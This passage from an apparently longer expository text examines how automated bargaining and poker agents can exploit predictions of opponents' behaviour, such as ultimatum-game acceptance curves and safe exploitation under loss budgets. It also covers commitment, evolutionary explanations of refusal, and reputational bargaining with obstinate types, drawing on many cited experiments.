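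So the provider gives up chips before it gets anything back. Haim and colleagues built one provider agent that assumed the customer would always reach the goal. It played the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, and its first offer was all 40 of its chips for 11 of hers. It finished with 205 points, 5 more than it started with, if she then reached the goal, and with 55 if she did not.

However, in games played only by humans, customers reached the goal 60 percent of the time in China, 83 percent in Israel and 93 percent in the US. Haim and colleagues gave a second provider agent these probabilities, and its first offers were smaller. The final scores in this table follow from the rules of the game.

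| Provider agent | Assumed chance of reaching the goal | Chips offered for 11 | Final score if she reaches it | Final score if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without error model | 100% | 40 | 205 | 55 |
| With error model, US | 93% | 33 | 240 | 90 |
| With error model, Israel | 83% | 26 | 275 | 125 |
| With error model, China | 60% | 19 | 310 | 160 |

At a 93 percent chance of success, the 40-chip contract is worth 194.5 points to the provider on average, less than the 200 it starts with. The provider breaks even only if customers reach the goal about 97 percent of the time.

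Each game paired one agent with two people, and Haim and colleagues compared the agent's score with those of human providers in games with three human players. In Israel, the agent with the error model averaged 239.7 points, compared with 200.0 for people (p < 0.03). In China, it averaged 254.7, compared with 220 for people, a borderline result (p = 0.05). In the US, the agents with and without the error model did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising because American customers made few mistakes and the two agents' offers were closest there.

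Haim and colleagues contradict themselves about how the agent without the error model performed compared with people. In their results section, they report no significant difference in any country, with the agent's average slightly higher in all three. They say in the introduction that people outperformed it in China, and in the discussion that people outperformed it in general. The error model's advantage is therefore clearer in the comparison with human providers than in the comparison between the two agents.

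The irrationality in this model was error rather than spite or protest at an unfair deal. Some customers gave away chips they needed to reach the goal, and others became so absorbed in negotiating that they let two rounds pass without moving. The model also made the agent less generous, whereas an agent that predicts angry refusals usually has to offer more. A contract is less valuable to the provider if the customer may fail to reach the goal, so the provider should offer fewer chips for it. On average, the agent with the error model gave away 12.6 more chips than it asked for, compared with 28.8 for the agent without it and 2.3 for human providers. Customers accepted the less generous contracts about as readily, with 71 percent of games ending in a contract, compared with 74 percent for the more generous agent.

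It is also unclear how much of the gain came from modelling errors, because Haim and colleagues made the second agent risk-averse at the same time. It valued its score s as 1 − e^(−αs), so each extra point counted for less than the one before. Risk aversion alone would make an agent pay less for a contract that might fail, and the experiment had no agent with only one of the two changes.

A follow-up in Israel came closer to the acceptance-curve calculation. Haim and colleagues looked in the human games for a level of benefit above which customers had accepted every offer, and chose 50 points, or ten chips, which was also generous enough to compete with the other provider. A new agent used this as its estimated acceptance threshold and offered 21 chips for 11, whereas the previous agent had offered 26. Customers accepted 77 percent of its contracts, compared with 76 percent before, and its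 average score rose from 239.7 to 265.3 (p < 0.05), so the previous agent had been offering more than it needed to. However, the improvement was measured in only 16 games, and the researchers estimated the threshold from fewer than 50 human offers.

An agent playing the customer could ignore people's irrationality and still do very well. Haim and colleagues' customer agent played the equilibrium strategy and asked for contracts that left the provider with only about 5 of the 150 bonus points. It averaged 403 points in Israel, where human customers averaged 294, and had similarly large leads in the other two countries. About 69 percent of its games ended with a person accepting such a contract. Haim and colleagues suggest that people accepted because competition between the providers outweighed concerns about fairness, as it did in the market experiments with several proposers.

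### Agents that learn from failed deals

An agent can also learn how much to demand without an explicit acceptance curve. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained agents to negotiate in English over books, hats and balls. Each side has private values for the items and can earn up to 10 points, but both get nothing if they fail to agree.

In the standard method, researchers train a model to imitate human negotiations and then train an agent to score as many points as possible against that model. About 80 percent of the human negotiations ended in a deal, so the model learned to accept almost any offer, and its chance of accepting fell far too little as offers got worse. An agent trained against it learned to demand a lot and concede little.

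Chawla and colleagues trained another agent, also rewarded only for its own points, against a partner that rarely compromised. Conversations that reached 20 messages without a deal counted as failures and scored zero points. They then had each agent negotiate with about 100 people online. Talks failed 19.8 percent of the time with the agent trained against the agreeable partner and 9.7 percent of the time with the one trained against the stubborn partner.

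The first agent averaged 6.96 points per deal and the second 6.54. Counting failed talks as zero, they averaged 5.58 and 5.90. The second agent took less from each deal but made more deals, like a proposer who raises his offer from $3 to $4. The difference between the agents' own scores was not statistically significant, but their human partners averaged 6.18 points with the second agent, compared with 4.70 with the first.

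The researchers also trained agents with a reward based on the Fehr–Schmidt formula, which subtracted three quarters of any gap between the two sides' scores. Only 5 to 6 percent of these agents' talks with people failed. There was no sign that accommodating people lowered the agents' own scores, which averaged between 5.80 and 6.04 points and again did not differ significantly from those of the selfish agents. The agent trained on the agreeable partner did worst when it met a copy of itself, averaging 1.07 points out of 10, because both sides usually kept repeating their demands until they ran out of messages.

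## Limiting the loss when the prediction is wrong

An acceptance curve measured on one group may not fit the next person an agent meets, and the best response to a wrong curve may earn less than an offer made without any prediction. Researchers who write poker programs face a similar problem when they try to win more from weak opponents without making their programs easy for strong ones to exploit. They have found ways to limit the loss from a wrong prediction, but their guarantees depend on a feature of poker that bargaining lacks.

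### Exploitability in zero-sum games

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, so one player wins exactly what the other loses. In such a game, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The exploitability of a strategy is how far its average result falls below that value against the opponent who plays best against it, so an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

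Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round. The value of the game is zero, and the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. If one player expects his opponent to play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, his best response is always to play paper, which earns him an average of 25 cents a round if he is right. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round, so the exploitability of always playing paper is $1 a round.

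Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how well a best response to one opponent does against others. They computed an approximate best response to each of seven poker programs and played it against the other six. They counted winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from A60 but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the others. A program that played close to equilibrium beat all seven but won only 93 from A60.

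### The restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues imagined a player who has a model of an old version of a program and expects the new version to play 75 percent of hands the same way. The player wants protection against the other 25 percent, where the program could do anything. Their solution, the restricted Nash response, is the agent's equilibrium strategy in a modified game where the opponent must follow the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible against the agent. Setting p to 0 gives the ordinary equilibrium, setting it to 1 gives the best response to the model, and values in between give a compromise.

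For the player who expects too much rock, the calculation gives three strategies.

| Value of p | Strategy | Average earnings if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 17 cents | 33 cents |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 25 cents | $1 |

When p is below two thirds, the opponent's free choices can offset the extra rock, so the player gains nothing by leaving the equilibrium. In the middle range of p, he gets two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the exploitability. He could earn the same 17 cents by playing only paper in two thirds of the rounds and the equilibrium in the rest, but his exploitability would be 67 cents.

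Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern in poker, where giving up a little of the gain greatly reduced exploitability. They also proved that, among all strategies that keep exploitability within some limit, a restricted response does best against the model.

### Exploiting only with past winnings

The restricted response still puts some money at risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent in a repeated game without risking the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains how this works. The agent begins with an equilibrium strategy and keeps a running total of "gifts", which are opponents' mistakes that have earned it more than the value of the game. It switches to a best response only when that response's exploitability is no greater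 than the total. When it cannot see everything the opponent did, it updates the total as if the hidden part had been as damaging as possible.

An opponent gives the agent a gift only by playing a strategy that is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move does equally well against the equilibrium strategy, an even mix of the three moves. An agent following this rule would therefore never exploit a player who overuses rock. If the rules made a player pay $1 for failing to choose in time, one such failure would let the agent safely play paper for one round.

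In large games, nobody can compute an exact equilibrium to start from, so Jeary and Turrini measure losses against the worst-case result of the agent's starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that the usual standard is too strict for strategies that are already somewhat exploitable. The paper requires only that adapting to an opponent not make the strategy more exploitable.

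### Exploiting more as confidence grows

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) raises p as evidence about the opponent accumulates. The agent starts at the equilibrium and counts how often the opponent takes each action in each type of situation. It gives each frequency a confidence interval that remains valid however often the agent checks it. It treats a deviation as real only when the whole interval is more than ten percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation the interval allows.

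The agent computes a restricted response to this cautious model, trying higher values of p as long as the possible expected loss stays within a fixed limit. Before it plays a new strategy, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against that strategy, and discards it if the amount exceeds the limit. If the model is wrong, the agent may win less than it could have, but its expected loss will not exceed the limit.

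Li and Huang tested the agent on Leduc hold'em, a miniature version of poker, against 24 flawed opponents. Each match lasted 800 hands, and the budget was 0.15 chips a hand. In the last fifth of the hands, the agent won 0.209 chips a hand more than the value of the game. An agent that waited for proof of a profit before switching to a full best response gained 0.034. A third agent played a full best response half the time and the equilibrium otherwise. It gained 0.227, but a perfect opponent could have won up to 2.04 chips a hand from it, almost 14 times the budget.

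Raising p gradually added little to the average gain, since an agent that kept p at 0.5 gained 0.193 and also happened to stay within the budget. Checking each strategy is useful because the agent does not have to guess a safe value of p. In a smaller comparison, an agent with p fixed at 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65 percent.

An agent that knew every opponent's strategy would have gained 1.169 chips a hand, more than five times as much. One obstacle is that small, widespread errors take a long time to detect. Li and Huang estimate that it takes around a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28 percent of the time rather than 10 percent. Among 12 opponents with such errors, the agent found something to exploit in only one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000.

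### A responder can refuse everything

In a zero-sum game, the opponent who does best for herself also does the most damage to the agent, so a strategy that protects the agent against a perfect opponent protects it against everyone. In the ultimatum game, however, a perfectly self-interested responder accepts $1, the best outcome for the proposer, while the most damaging responder refuses every offer and leaves him with nothing. The proposer's guaranteed payoff is therefore zero whatever he offers, so a rule that limits how far his payoff may fall below that guarantee does not exclude any offer.

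*Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) identifies this problem in games that are not zero-sum. If the opponent has a punishing move that hurts the agent equally whatever the agent does, an agent following such a safety rule best-responds to its prediction. Refusing an offer is one such move. Li and Huang's check does not help either, because it measures how much the opponent can win. In poker, that amount equals the agent's loss, but when a responder refuses $2, both sides lose money.

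Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, proposes a cautious approach to games of any kind. The agent assumes that, with probability ε, the opponent will try to minimise the agent's payoff, and will otherwise best-respond. In one example, two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 10. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90 percent of the time. A driver who thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the other is out to hurt him should always swerve.

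Swerving limits the driver's loss to 1, but no offer gives the proposer similar protection. If the responder has a probability ε of being hostile and refusing everything, the proposer's average earnings from every offer shrink by the same factor, 1 − ε, so his best offer doesn't change. With ε at 20 percent, an equal split earns him an average of $3.84 against Calvillo and Burgeno's students instead of $4.80, and an offer of $4 earns $3.79 instead of $4.74. If he expects a responder who isn't hostile to be purely self-interested, his best offer is $1, with or without the risk of hostility.

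### Hedging towards a "rational" responder

Ganzfried notes that replacing the worst case in his method with a prediction turns the method into a version of the restricted response for other games. In Damer and Gini's similar method, the agent assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with some probability and otherwise best-responds to the agent's strategy.

Suppose a proposer applies this idea to the $10 game. With probability p, the responder behaves like Calvillo and Burgeno's students, who accept an offer of x dollars at some rate q. Otherwise she is self-interested and accepts any positive offer. The proposer then expects to earn

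(10 − x) × [p × q + (1 − p)].

| Offer | p = 1 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.80 | $3.60 | $5.40 | $9.00 |
| $2 | $2.16 | $3.62 | $5.08 | $8.00 |
| $3 | $3.15 | $4.11 | $5.08 | $7.00 |
| $4 | $4.74 | $5.06 | $5.37 | $6.00 |
| $5 | $4.80 | $4.85 | $4.90 | $5.00 |

The best offer is $5 if p is above about 0.94, $4 if it is between about 0.51 and 0.94, and $1 if it is lower. A small change in p around 0.51 therefore moves the best offer straight from $4 to $1, skipping $2 and $3. Damer and Gini found similar jumps in other games.

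A proposer who sets p at 0.5 as a precaution will therefore offer $1 and expect to average $5.40. If the responders are like the students, they will refuse 80 percent of his offers, and he will average $1.80. If he had trusted the prediction completely, he would have offered $5, had 4 percent of his offers refused, and averaged $4.80. Lowering p protects an agent in poker because it prepares the agent for a tougher opponent, but here it prepares the proposer for an easier one, which makes his offer riskier. He should lower p only if he has evidence that some responders will accept any offer.

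A cautious proposer has to allow for a responder who is tougher than he predicts. Suppose he thinks he is facing one of the students who scored high on the reflection test, against whom offering $4 earns him $5.52 on average and offering $5 earns him $4.95. If she might instead refuse anything below half, he should offer $4 only if he is at least 90 percent sure of his prediction. Offering $5 costs him at most 57 cents a game on average, but it does not guarantee a deal, because she may still refuse.

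### Usable limits on the loss

A minimum acceptable deal can guarantee the proposer a payoff if he has an outside option. If he can get $3 elsewhere, he should never offer more than $7, so that he gets at least $3 whether she accepts or refuses. He can raise this guarantee only by finding a better alternative before he bargains. Setting his minimum above his outside option doesn't raise it, but does limit how much he can give away because of a bad prediction.

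The agent can also cap the risk of refusal and choose the best offer under that cap. Against the full group of students, a 10 percent cap allows only the $5 offer out of the five, while a 25 percent cap also allows $4. A strict cap can be expensive, since a 5 percent cap would force the proposer to offer $5 to the high scorers as well.

A cap depends on the accuracy of the predicted refusal rates, so the agent should allow for error in them. If people have accepted $4 in eight cases out of ten, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be as low as 49 percent, the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. After 80 acceptances out of 100, the lower end is above 70 percent. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar approach, in which the agent considers a set of strategies that very probably includes the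 opponent's real one and exploits the opponent only after enough observations. A bargaining agent could likewise consider a set of acceptance curves and choose the offer with the best result under the least favourable curve.

Caution can also make an agent too defensive. Damer and Gini point out that an agent using their method settles for the guaranteed minimum against a mildly hostile opponent, though it might do better by giving that opponent a stronger incentive to cooperate. In bargaining, that would mean raising the offer.

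If the agent makes many offers, it can run small tests. Suppose it normally offers $5, which 96 percent of people accept. Offering $4 would earn more if more than 80 percent accepted. Trying $4 on 100 people would cost about $6 in total if they were like the full group of students, and would earn an extra $57 if they were like the high scorers. The result would have a standard error of about four percentage points, which is small enough to recognise the high scorers' 92 percent but too large to distinguish 79 percent from 80. Testing $3 on 100 people like the full group would cost about $165.

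The agent should decide in advance how many tests to run. In Li and Huang's experiment, the agent that waited for proof used a tenth of its hands to test any weakness it suspected. Against three of the 24 opponents it never reached a conclusion, and the cost of the tests left it with an overall loss. A refusal costs less in a small deal, but people also refuse low offers more often when little is at stake, so tests on small deals may overstate refusals in larger ones.

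### How an opponent can fake a pattern

An opponent who knows that the agent learns from her behaviour can mislead it. Li and Huang tested their agent against a poker opponent that played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response to the agent's new strategy. With a loss budget, the agent lost 0.009 chips a hand on average, compared with 1.25 without one.

A long record can make an agent slower to notice such a change. Damer and Gini had agents play an opponent that watched for 50 rounds and then best-responded to what it had seen. By then, the agents that relied on their predictions were very confident in them and adjusted more slowly than an algorithm that made no predictions. Damer and Gini also cite work by de Cote and Jennings in which an opponent deceives an agent that expects past frequencies to continue. The opponent chooses a sequence of moves that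 looks random to the agent but earns more than random play with the same frequencies would.

A poker player can profit by faking weakness, because she wins what the agent later loses. A responder in the ultimatum game usually gains nothing by attracting a $1 offer, since she can only take the dollar or refuse it. She might still try to attract one out of spite or to help someone else. For example, a seller could accept low bids on cheap items so that the agent bids too little for a valuable one and loses it to her business partner.

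The responder has much more to gain by faking toughness, because a proposer who relies on the students' acceptance rates will offer $5 to someone he has seen refuse $3, but only $3 to someone who accepted it. If she would really be content with $3, refusing it loses her $3 once but gains her $2 on each later offer, so she is ahead after two offers. The proposer has no obvious reason to suspect her, because 55 percent of the students also refused $3.

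*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) studies deception in a 12-round ultimatum game between agents that reason about each other to different depths. The deeper they reason, the more complex the manipulation becomes. The proposed defence is to look for behaviour that does not fit the agent's model of its opponent. This may not catch the responder who fakes a $5 threshold, because she behaves exactly like someone who really has one. *The Gift Exchange Game* (Damer, Gini and Rosenschein, 2019) instead uses a computer search to find the best ways for a manipulator to steer an opponent that learns.

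A bargaining agent can give more weight to evidence that its opponent is less likely to have faked. Refusing $300 out of $1,000 is stronger evidence of a high threshold than refusing $3 out of $10, because a bluff would cost her more. Her behavior when she did not expect the agent to find out is also more informative than a refusal she knew it would see.

A maximum offer also limits what a responder can gain by pretending to need more than she does. If the proposer never offers more than $5, a responder who would accept $3 can gain at most $2 a round this way. If he will go as high as the $7 his outside option allows, she can gain $4. This is a reason to set the maximum near the $4 or $5 calculated from the acceptance curve, even though he will then lose some deals with the roughly 4 percent of people who really do refuse an equal split.

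## How giving way to stubbornness can reward it

A responder with a $5 threshold profits when the proposer adjusts his offers to her record, whether the threshold is real or faked. If proposers always offer people the least they will accept, anyone who can become harder to please has a reason to do so.

### Visible and hidden thresholds

A proposer who is splitting $10 and can see each responder's threshold will offer exactly that amount. A responder who accepts $1 gets $1, and one who insists on $9 gets $9, because the proposer would rather keep $1 than nothing. A responder therefore gains a dollar for each dollar she adds to her threshold.

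If thresholds are hidden, the proposer has to make everyone the same offer, say $4. A responder who would have accepted $1 gets $4, while one who insists on $9 refuses and gets nothing. A high threshold no longer brings a better offer, and it costs the responder money whenever the offer is below it.

In most real cases, the proposer recognises a responder's threshold only some of the time. Suppose he does so with probability q and otherwise offers $4. A responder with a threshold of $4 earns $4 either way. With a threshold of $9, she rejects the $4 offer and earns 9q on average, which is more than $4 if q is above 44 percent. If he never offers more than $5, her best stubborn threshold is $5, which beats $4 only if q is above 80 percent. An agent that gets better at recognising its opponents' thresholds therefore makes stubbornness more profitable, unless it limits how much it will offer.

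Refusals that other proposers don't see can still raise offers, but the benefit goes to other responders. *The nature of human altruism*, by Fehr and Fischbacher, describes an experiment in which ten proposers met a different responder in each of ten rounds. After a refusal, proposers raised their next offer by 7 percent of the money being divided, or 70 cents out of $10. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, since refusals mostly follow unusually low offers. Taken at face value, the figure means that a responder who refuses $2 loses that money, and a stranger gets 70 cents more. If the increase lasted for three rounds, later responders would gain $2.10 in total, but a self-interested responder would leave the refusing to someone else.

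### Binding oneself in advance

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1950s why a bargainer might want to lose the ability to accept a bad deal: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of a book on game theory. He then saw it confirmed repeatedly in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

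A contract can do this in the $10 game. Before the proposer makes his offer, the responder signs an agreement to pay a friend $8 if she accepts less than $8. Accepting $7 would now leave her $1 worse off than refusing, so the proposer does best to offer $8 and keep $2, and she never has to pay her friend. By signing first, she has made him a take-it-or-leave-it offer, even though the rules give that move to the proposer.

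The contract works only if she cannot cancel it and the proposer knows about it in time. If he hasn't heard of it and offers $4, she has to refuse. If he has already signed a contract of his own that forbids any offer above $3, neither can give way and both get nothing. Software may make such commitments easier to verify, which is especially relevant when AI agents bargain with each other.

Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can commit a person to an action as a contract would. In one of his examples, a man would lose more in wages by going to court over a stolen briefcase than the briefcase is worth. A thief who expects him to act on that calculation will steal it, but a thief who knows he would be furious enough to go to court anyway will leave it alone. Similarly, a responder with a known temper can get a better offer without signing anything.

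This works only if other people can recognise her temper and it is hard to fake. If anyone could look angry at will, proposers would learn to ignore anger, and people who really were angry would lose deals. Frank's argument therefore explains why a capacity for anger might benefit someone over a lifetime among people who know each other. It does not imply that people benefit from refusing a stranger's anonymous $2 offer, although many do refuse it, as the hidden refusals in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues showed.

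### How refusal may have evolved

Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether people who refuse low offers would become more common over time. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced an approach in which evolution acts on preferences instead of directly on behavior. Players act on their preferences, but the money they earn determines how quickly those preferences spread. A responder who hates a $2 offer enough to refuse it makes no money by refusing. But if proposers can see her preference, they offer her more, and her preference spreads.

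Nowak (2000) showed that fairness also evolves when proposers can't see a responder's preferences directly but can get some information about which deals the responder has accepted before. In such a model, refusing a low offer means losing that amount now, but it can lead to better offers later.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya compared observable and unobservable preferences more generally in 2007. If players always see each other's preferences, evolutionarily stable behaviour has to be efficient, meaning that players do not waste possible gains. If they never see them, stable behaviour has to be a Nash equilibrium in terms of money alone. These results concern symmetric games, but applied loosely to the $10 game, they allow for high thresholds even when these are hidden. A responder who would refuse anything under $5 loses nothing as long as everyone offers $5. She loses money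 only if some proposers start to offer less, by mistake or as an experiment.

Refusal can also spread when nobody observes it, because evolution rewards doing better than others. A responder who accepts $2 falls $6 behind the proposer, while one who refuses stays level with him, which protects her position in a group of two. In a group of 100, however, giving up $2 also puts her behind her 98 other rivals. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler found in 1999 that a taste for punishing unfair offers can survive in small groups for this kind of reason. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues note in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* that the most successful demand in such models shrinks in proportion to the number of other players, and is negligible in all but the smallest groups.

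Rand and colleagues proposed another route, which relies on chance. They simulated 100 players, each with a fixed offer and a fixed minimum demand, who all played one another. Players sometimes copied others, usually more successful ones, and sometimes tried a random new strategy. When players almost always copied the most successful, offers and demands fell close to zero. When copying was less accurate, for a range of settings, average offers settled between 30 and 50 percent and average demands between 20 and 35 percent, close to what people do in experiments.

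In the simulation by Rand and colleagues, the most common strategy had a demand well above zero, which they argue noise alone would not produce. This matters because completely random copying would push both averages to 50 percent, so averages between zero and one half might otherwise just reflect a mixture of selfishness and noise. Their explanation is that refusing low offers helps a strategy in a direct contest with one rival strategy, even though it costs money. They had to choose the amount of randomness to match the human data, so the simulation shows only that fairness could have evolved this way.

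Patrick Forber and Rory Smead added spite in a 2014 model where players meet others who behave differently from themselves more often than chance would predict. A spiteful player, who makes low offers but refuses them from others, then mostly harms people unlike herself, and this can help her strategy spread. Both fair play and spite became more likely to evolve under these conditions. A proposer who raises his offers because of spiteful players may see more equal splits even if nobody he meets cares about equality.

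### Imitating an obstinate bargainer

Most negotiations allow more than one offer, so a bargainer can hold out to see whether the other side gives way. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies bargaining in which each side might be obstinate, meaning that it makes one fixed demand and never gives way. A rational player can imitate an obstinate one by making the same demand and waiting, but if she makes any other offer, she reveals that she is rational. Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers frequently, revealing this is about as bad for her as conceding, so her only real decision is when to give in.

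Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, trace the reason to a result by Roger Myerson about a player who may be obstinate and an opponent who is known to be rational. The opponent will delay only if he expects her to give up soon. The longer she holds out, the more convinced he becomes that she is obstinate, so by some point he would certainly concede. Just before that point, she has no reason to give up, so he has no reason to wait. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, so he concedes almost immediately.

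If both players may be obstinate, neither has to give in straight away. Suppose a buyer and a seller are dividing a $10 gain and each demands $6. Whoever concedes gets $4. Both discount the future at 10 percent per period, so waiting one period costs the buyer 10 percent of his $4, or 40 cents. If the seller concedes first, he gets $6, which is $2 more than he would get by conceding. He is indifferent between waiting and conceding if she concedes at a rate of 0.40/2 = 0.2 per period. If she conceded faster, he would always wait, and if she conceded more slowly, he would give in now. In equilibrium, both players must be indifferent, so both concede at this rate.

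In general, if αS and αB are the shares that the seller and buyer demand, and rB is the buyer's discount rate, the seller concedes at the rate

λS = rB × (1 − αS) / (αS + αB − 1).

With the numbers above, this is 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2. The buyer's rate has the same form, with the two players' roles exchanged.

Only rational players ever concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely he is to be obstinate. If the initial probability that he is obstinate is z and he does not concede at the start, it rises to z × e^(λt) after t periods. With z at 5 percent and λ at 0.2, the probability reaches 14 percent after five periods, 37 percent after ten, and 100 percent after −ln(0.05)/0.2, or about 15 periods. By then every rational player has conceded, and the only bargains left are the one in 400 in which both sides are obstinate, which never end in agreement.

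Most bargains end much sooner. The two sides together concede at a rate of 0.4 per period, so the average wait is about 2.5 periods. But each rational player expects only $4, the same as he or she would get by conceding immediately, so two rational players together lose $2 of the $10 to delay. A truly obstinate player expects about $3.96, so being unable to give way costs only 4 cents.

Both players must become certain at the same moment that the other is stubborn. Suppose the buyer became certain first. If rational, he would then give up at once. Knowing this, a rational seller would stop conceding shortly beforehand and wait for him to give up, so he would no longer be indifferent between giving up and holding out.

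Now suppose the seller's initial probability of being obstinate is 10 percent. It would reach 100 percent after 11.5 periods, while the buyer's would still take 15. For both to reach 100 percent at the same time, the buyer has to concede at the start with probability 1 − 5/10, or one half. That is an average across all buyers, including obstinate ones, who never concede, so a rational buyer concedes immediately about 53 percent of the time. If the buyer does not concede then, his probability of being obstinate doubles to 10 percent, matching the seller's. A rational seller now expects ½ × $6 + ½ × $4 = $5.

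| Chance the buyer is obstinate | Chance the seller is obstinate | Chance the buyer concedes at once | Rational buyer expects | Rational seller expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 99% | $4.00 | $5.98 |

The seller gains a dollar by seeming twice as likely to be obstinate, but loses it if the buyer does the same. In the last row, the seller knows the buyer is almost certainly rational. They agree quickly and waste very little, but the seller gets nearly all of the $6 she demands.

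An agent widely known to always best-respond is in this buyer's position. The buyer in the table gets as much as $4 only because obstinate sellers demand no more than $6. Abreu and Gul prove that as the chance that one side is obstinate falls to zero, while the other side's chance stays fixed, a rational bargainer on the other side earns close to the highest amount that any obstinate type on that side demands. If a few sellers never accept less than $9, rational sellers can imitate them and leave the agent with about $1.

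### Moderate demands and outside options

When both sides might be obstinate, a smaller demand can earn more than a larger one. If the seller asks for $5.50, the buyer still asks for $6, and each has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate, the buyer concedes at once about 28 percent of the time. The seller then expects $4.42, up from $4 when she asked for $6. The buyer loses less by giving in to the smaller demand, so the seller must be more likely to concede at any moment to keep him indifferent between giving in and waiting. Her reputation for obstinacy therefore grows faster while she holds out.

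Abreu and Gul show that this advantage becomes decisive when obstinate types are very rare on both sides and, between them, make many different demands. The players then agree without delay, and their shares depend only on how patient each one is. Equally patient players get half each, while a player who discounts the future twice as quickly as the other gets a third. The possibility of obstinacy can therefore lead to fair splits, provided neither side is much less likely to be obstinate than the other.

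Fanning and Wolitzky also describe an earlier result of Wolitzky's that does not require players to know each other's strategies. A player announces a path of demands and becomes committed to it with probability z. She can guarantee herself a share of 1/(1 − ln z) against an opponent who is not committed and responds rationally to some belief about her. If z is 5 percent, that share is about $2.50 of $10. To guarantee it, she announces a demand that starts at $2.50 and rises over time to compensate her for any delay.

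A good outside option reduces the reward for pretending to be stubborn. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel studied bargainers who can leave at any time. If the buyer and seller could each get $4.50 elsewhere, neither would concede to a $6 demand, which leaves only $4 of the $10. A player who convinced the other that she was obstinate would make him leave, so both reveal that they are rational and agree on a split near $5. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that this works best against a small number of aggressive types. If an obstinate player demands only $5.20, the other side gets $4.80 by conceding, which is still more than the $4.50 available elsewhere.

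The model assumes that obstinate types exist. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi explained how such types could persist. They assumed that sophisticated reasoning slightly lowers a player's payoff, a loss that obstinate players avoid. In a stable population, any type that demands more than half must then coexist with one that demands exactly the remainder. For example, players who always insist on $6 need others who always demand $4. The players who demand $4 protect the population against greedier newcomers, who would demand more than $6 and fail to reach a deal with them.

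Shinsuke Kambe instead assumed that bargainers start out rational but may become attached to whatever they demand. In his model, they choose demands that add up to the full amount and agree at once. If both are equally patient, and the seller has a 10 percent chance of becoming attached and the buyer 5 percent, the seller gets about $5.65 and the buyer $4.35. The seller gets more because she is more likely to become stubborn, even though neither of them holds out.

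### Experiments with reputations

Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether people raise the minimum offer they will accept when proposers can see their past refusals. Responders played ten ultimatum games with those refusals visible and ten with them hidden, each time against a new proposer. In every game they stated their minimum out of 10.

Responders' average threshold was about 3 when refusals were hidden and more than 4 when they were public. It jumped as soon as the public games began, and for people who played those games first, it dropped as soon as they ended. Of the 94 responders, 82 percent had a higher average threshold in the public games, and the rest kept theirs about the same. Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that people who refuse anonymous offers understand when a reputation is useful, so confusion about reputation cannot explain their anonymous refusals.

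Oosterbeek and colleagues found that stated thresholds tend to exaggerate refusals. But responders stated them in both conditions, so the difference between conditions is more reliable than the levels. The 3 they demanded in private is a reasonable estimate of their preference, and the additional 1 or so they demanded when proposers could see their records is a policy. A proposer who pays everyone's threshold would give the same people about $1 more per $10 deal just because he can see those records.

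Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the Abreu–Gul model. Two players made demands at the same time, and if these were incompatible, each could hold out or concede as time passed. In some sessions, players did not know whether their opponent was another person or a computer that never gave way. These players made the computer's demand more often than players in sessions without computers did, so they were evidently imitating it. Some instead made demands that immediately gave an obstinate opponent what it wanted, like the yielding types in Abreu and Sethi's theory.

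The model predicted the amounts less well. Embrey and colleagues found that people made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the theory predicts. Many others asked for an equal split instead of imitating the computer. An agent that relied on the model would therefore expect fewer fair-minded opponents and shorter conflicts than it would find.

Heggedal and colleagues later added outside options to the same design. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, players imitated the aggressive computer less, as Compte and Jehiel had predicted, but they also walked away too often, so total gains did not improve.

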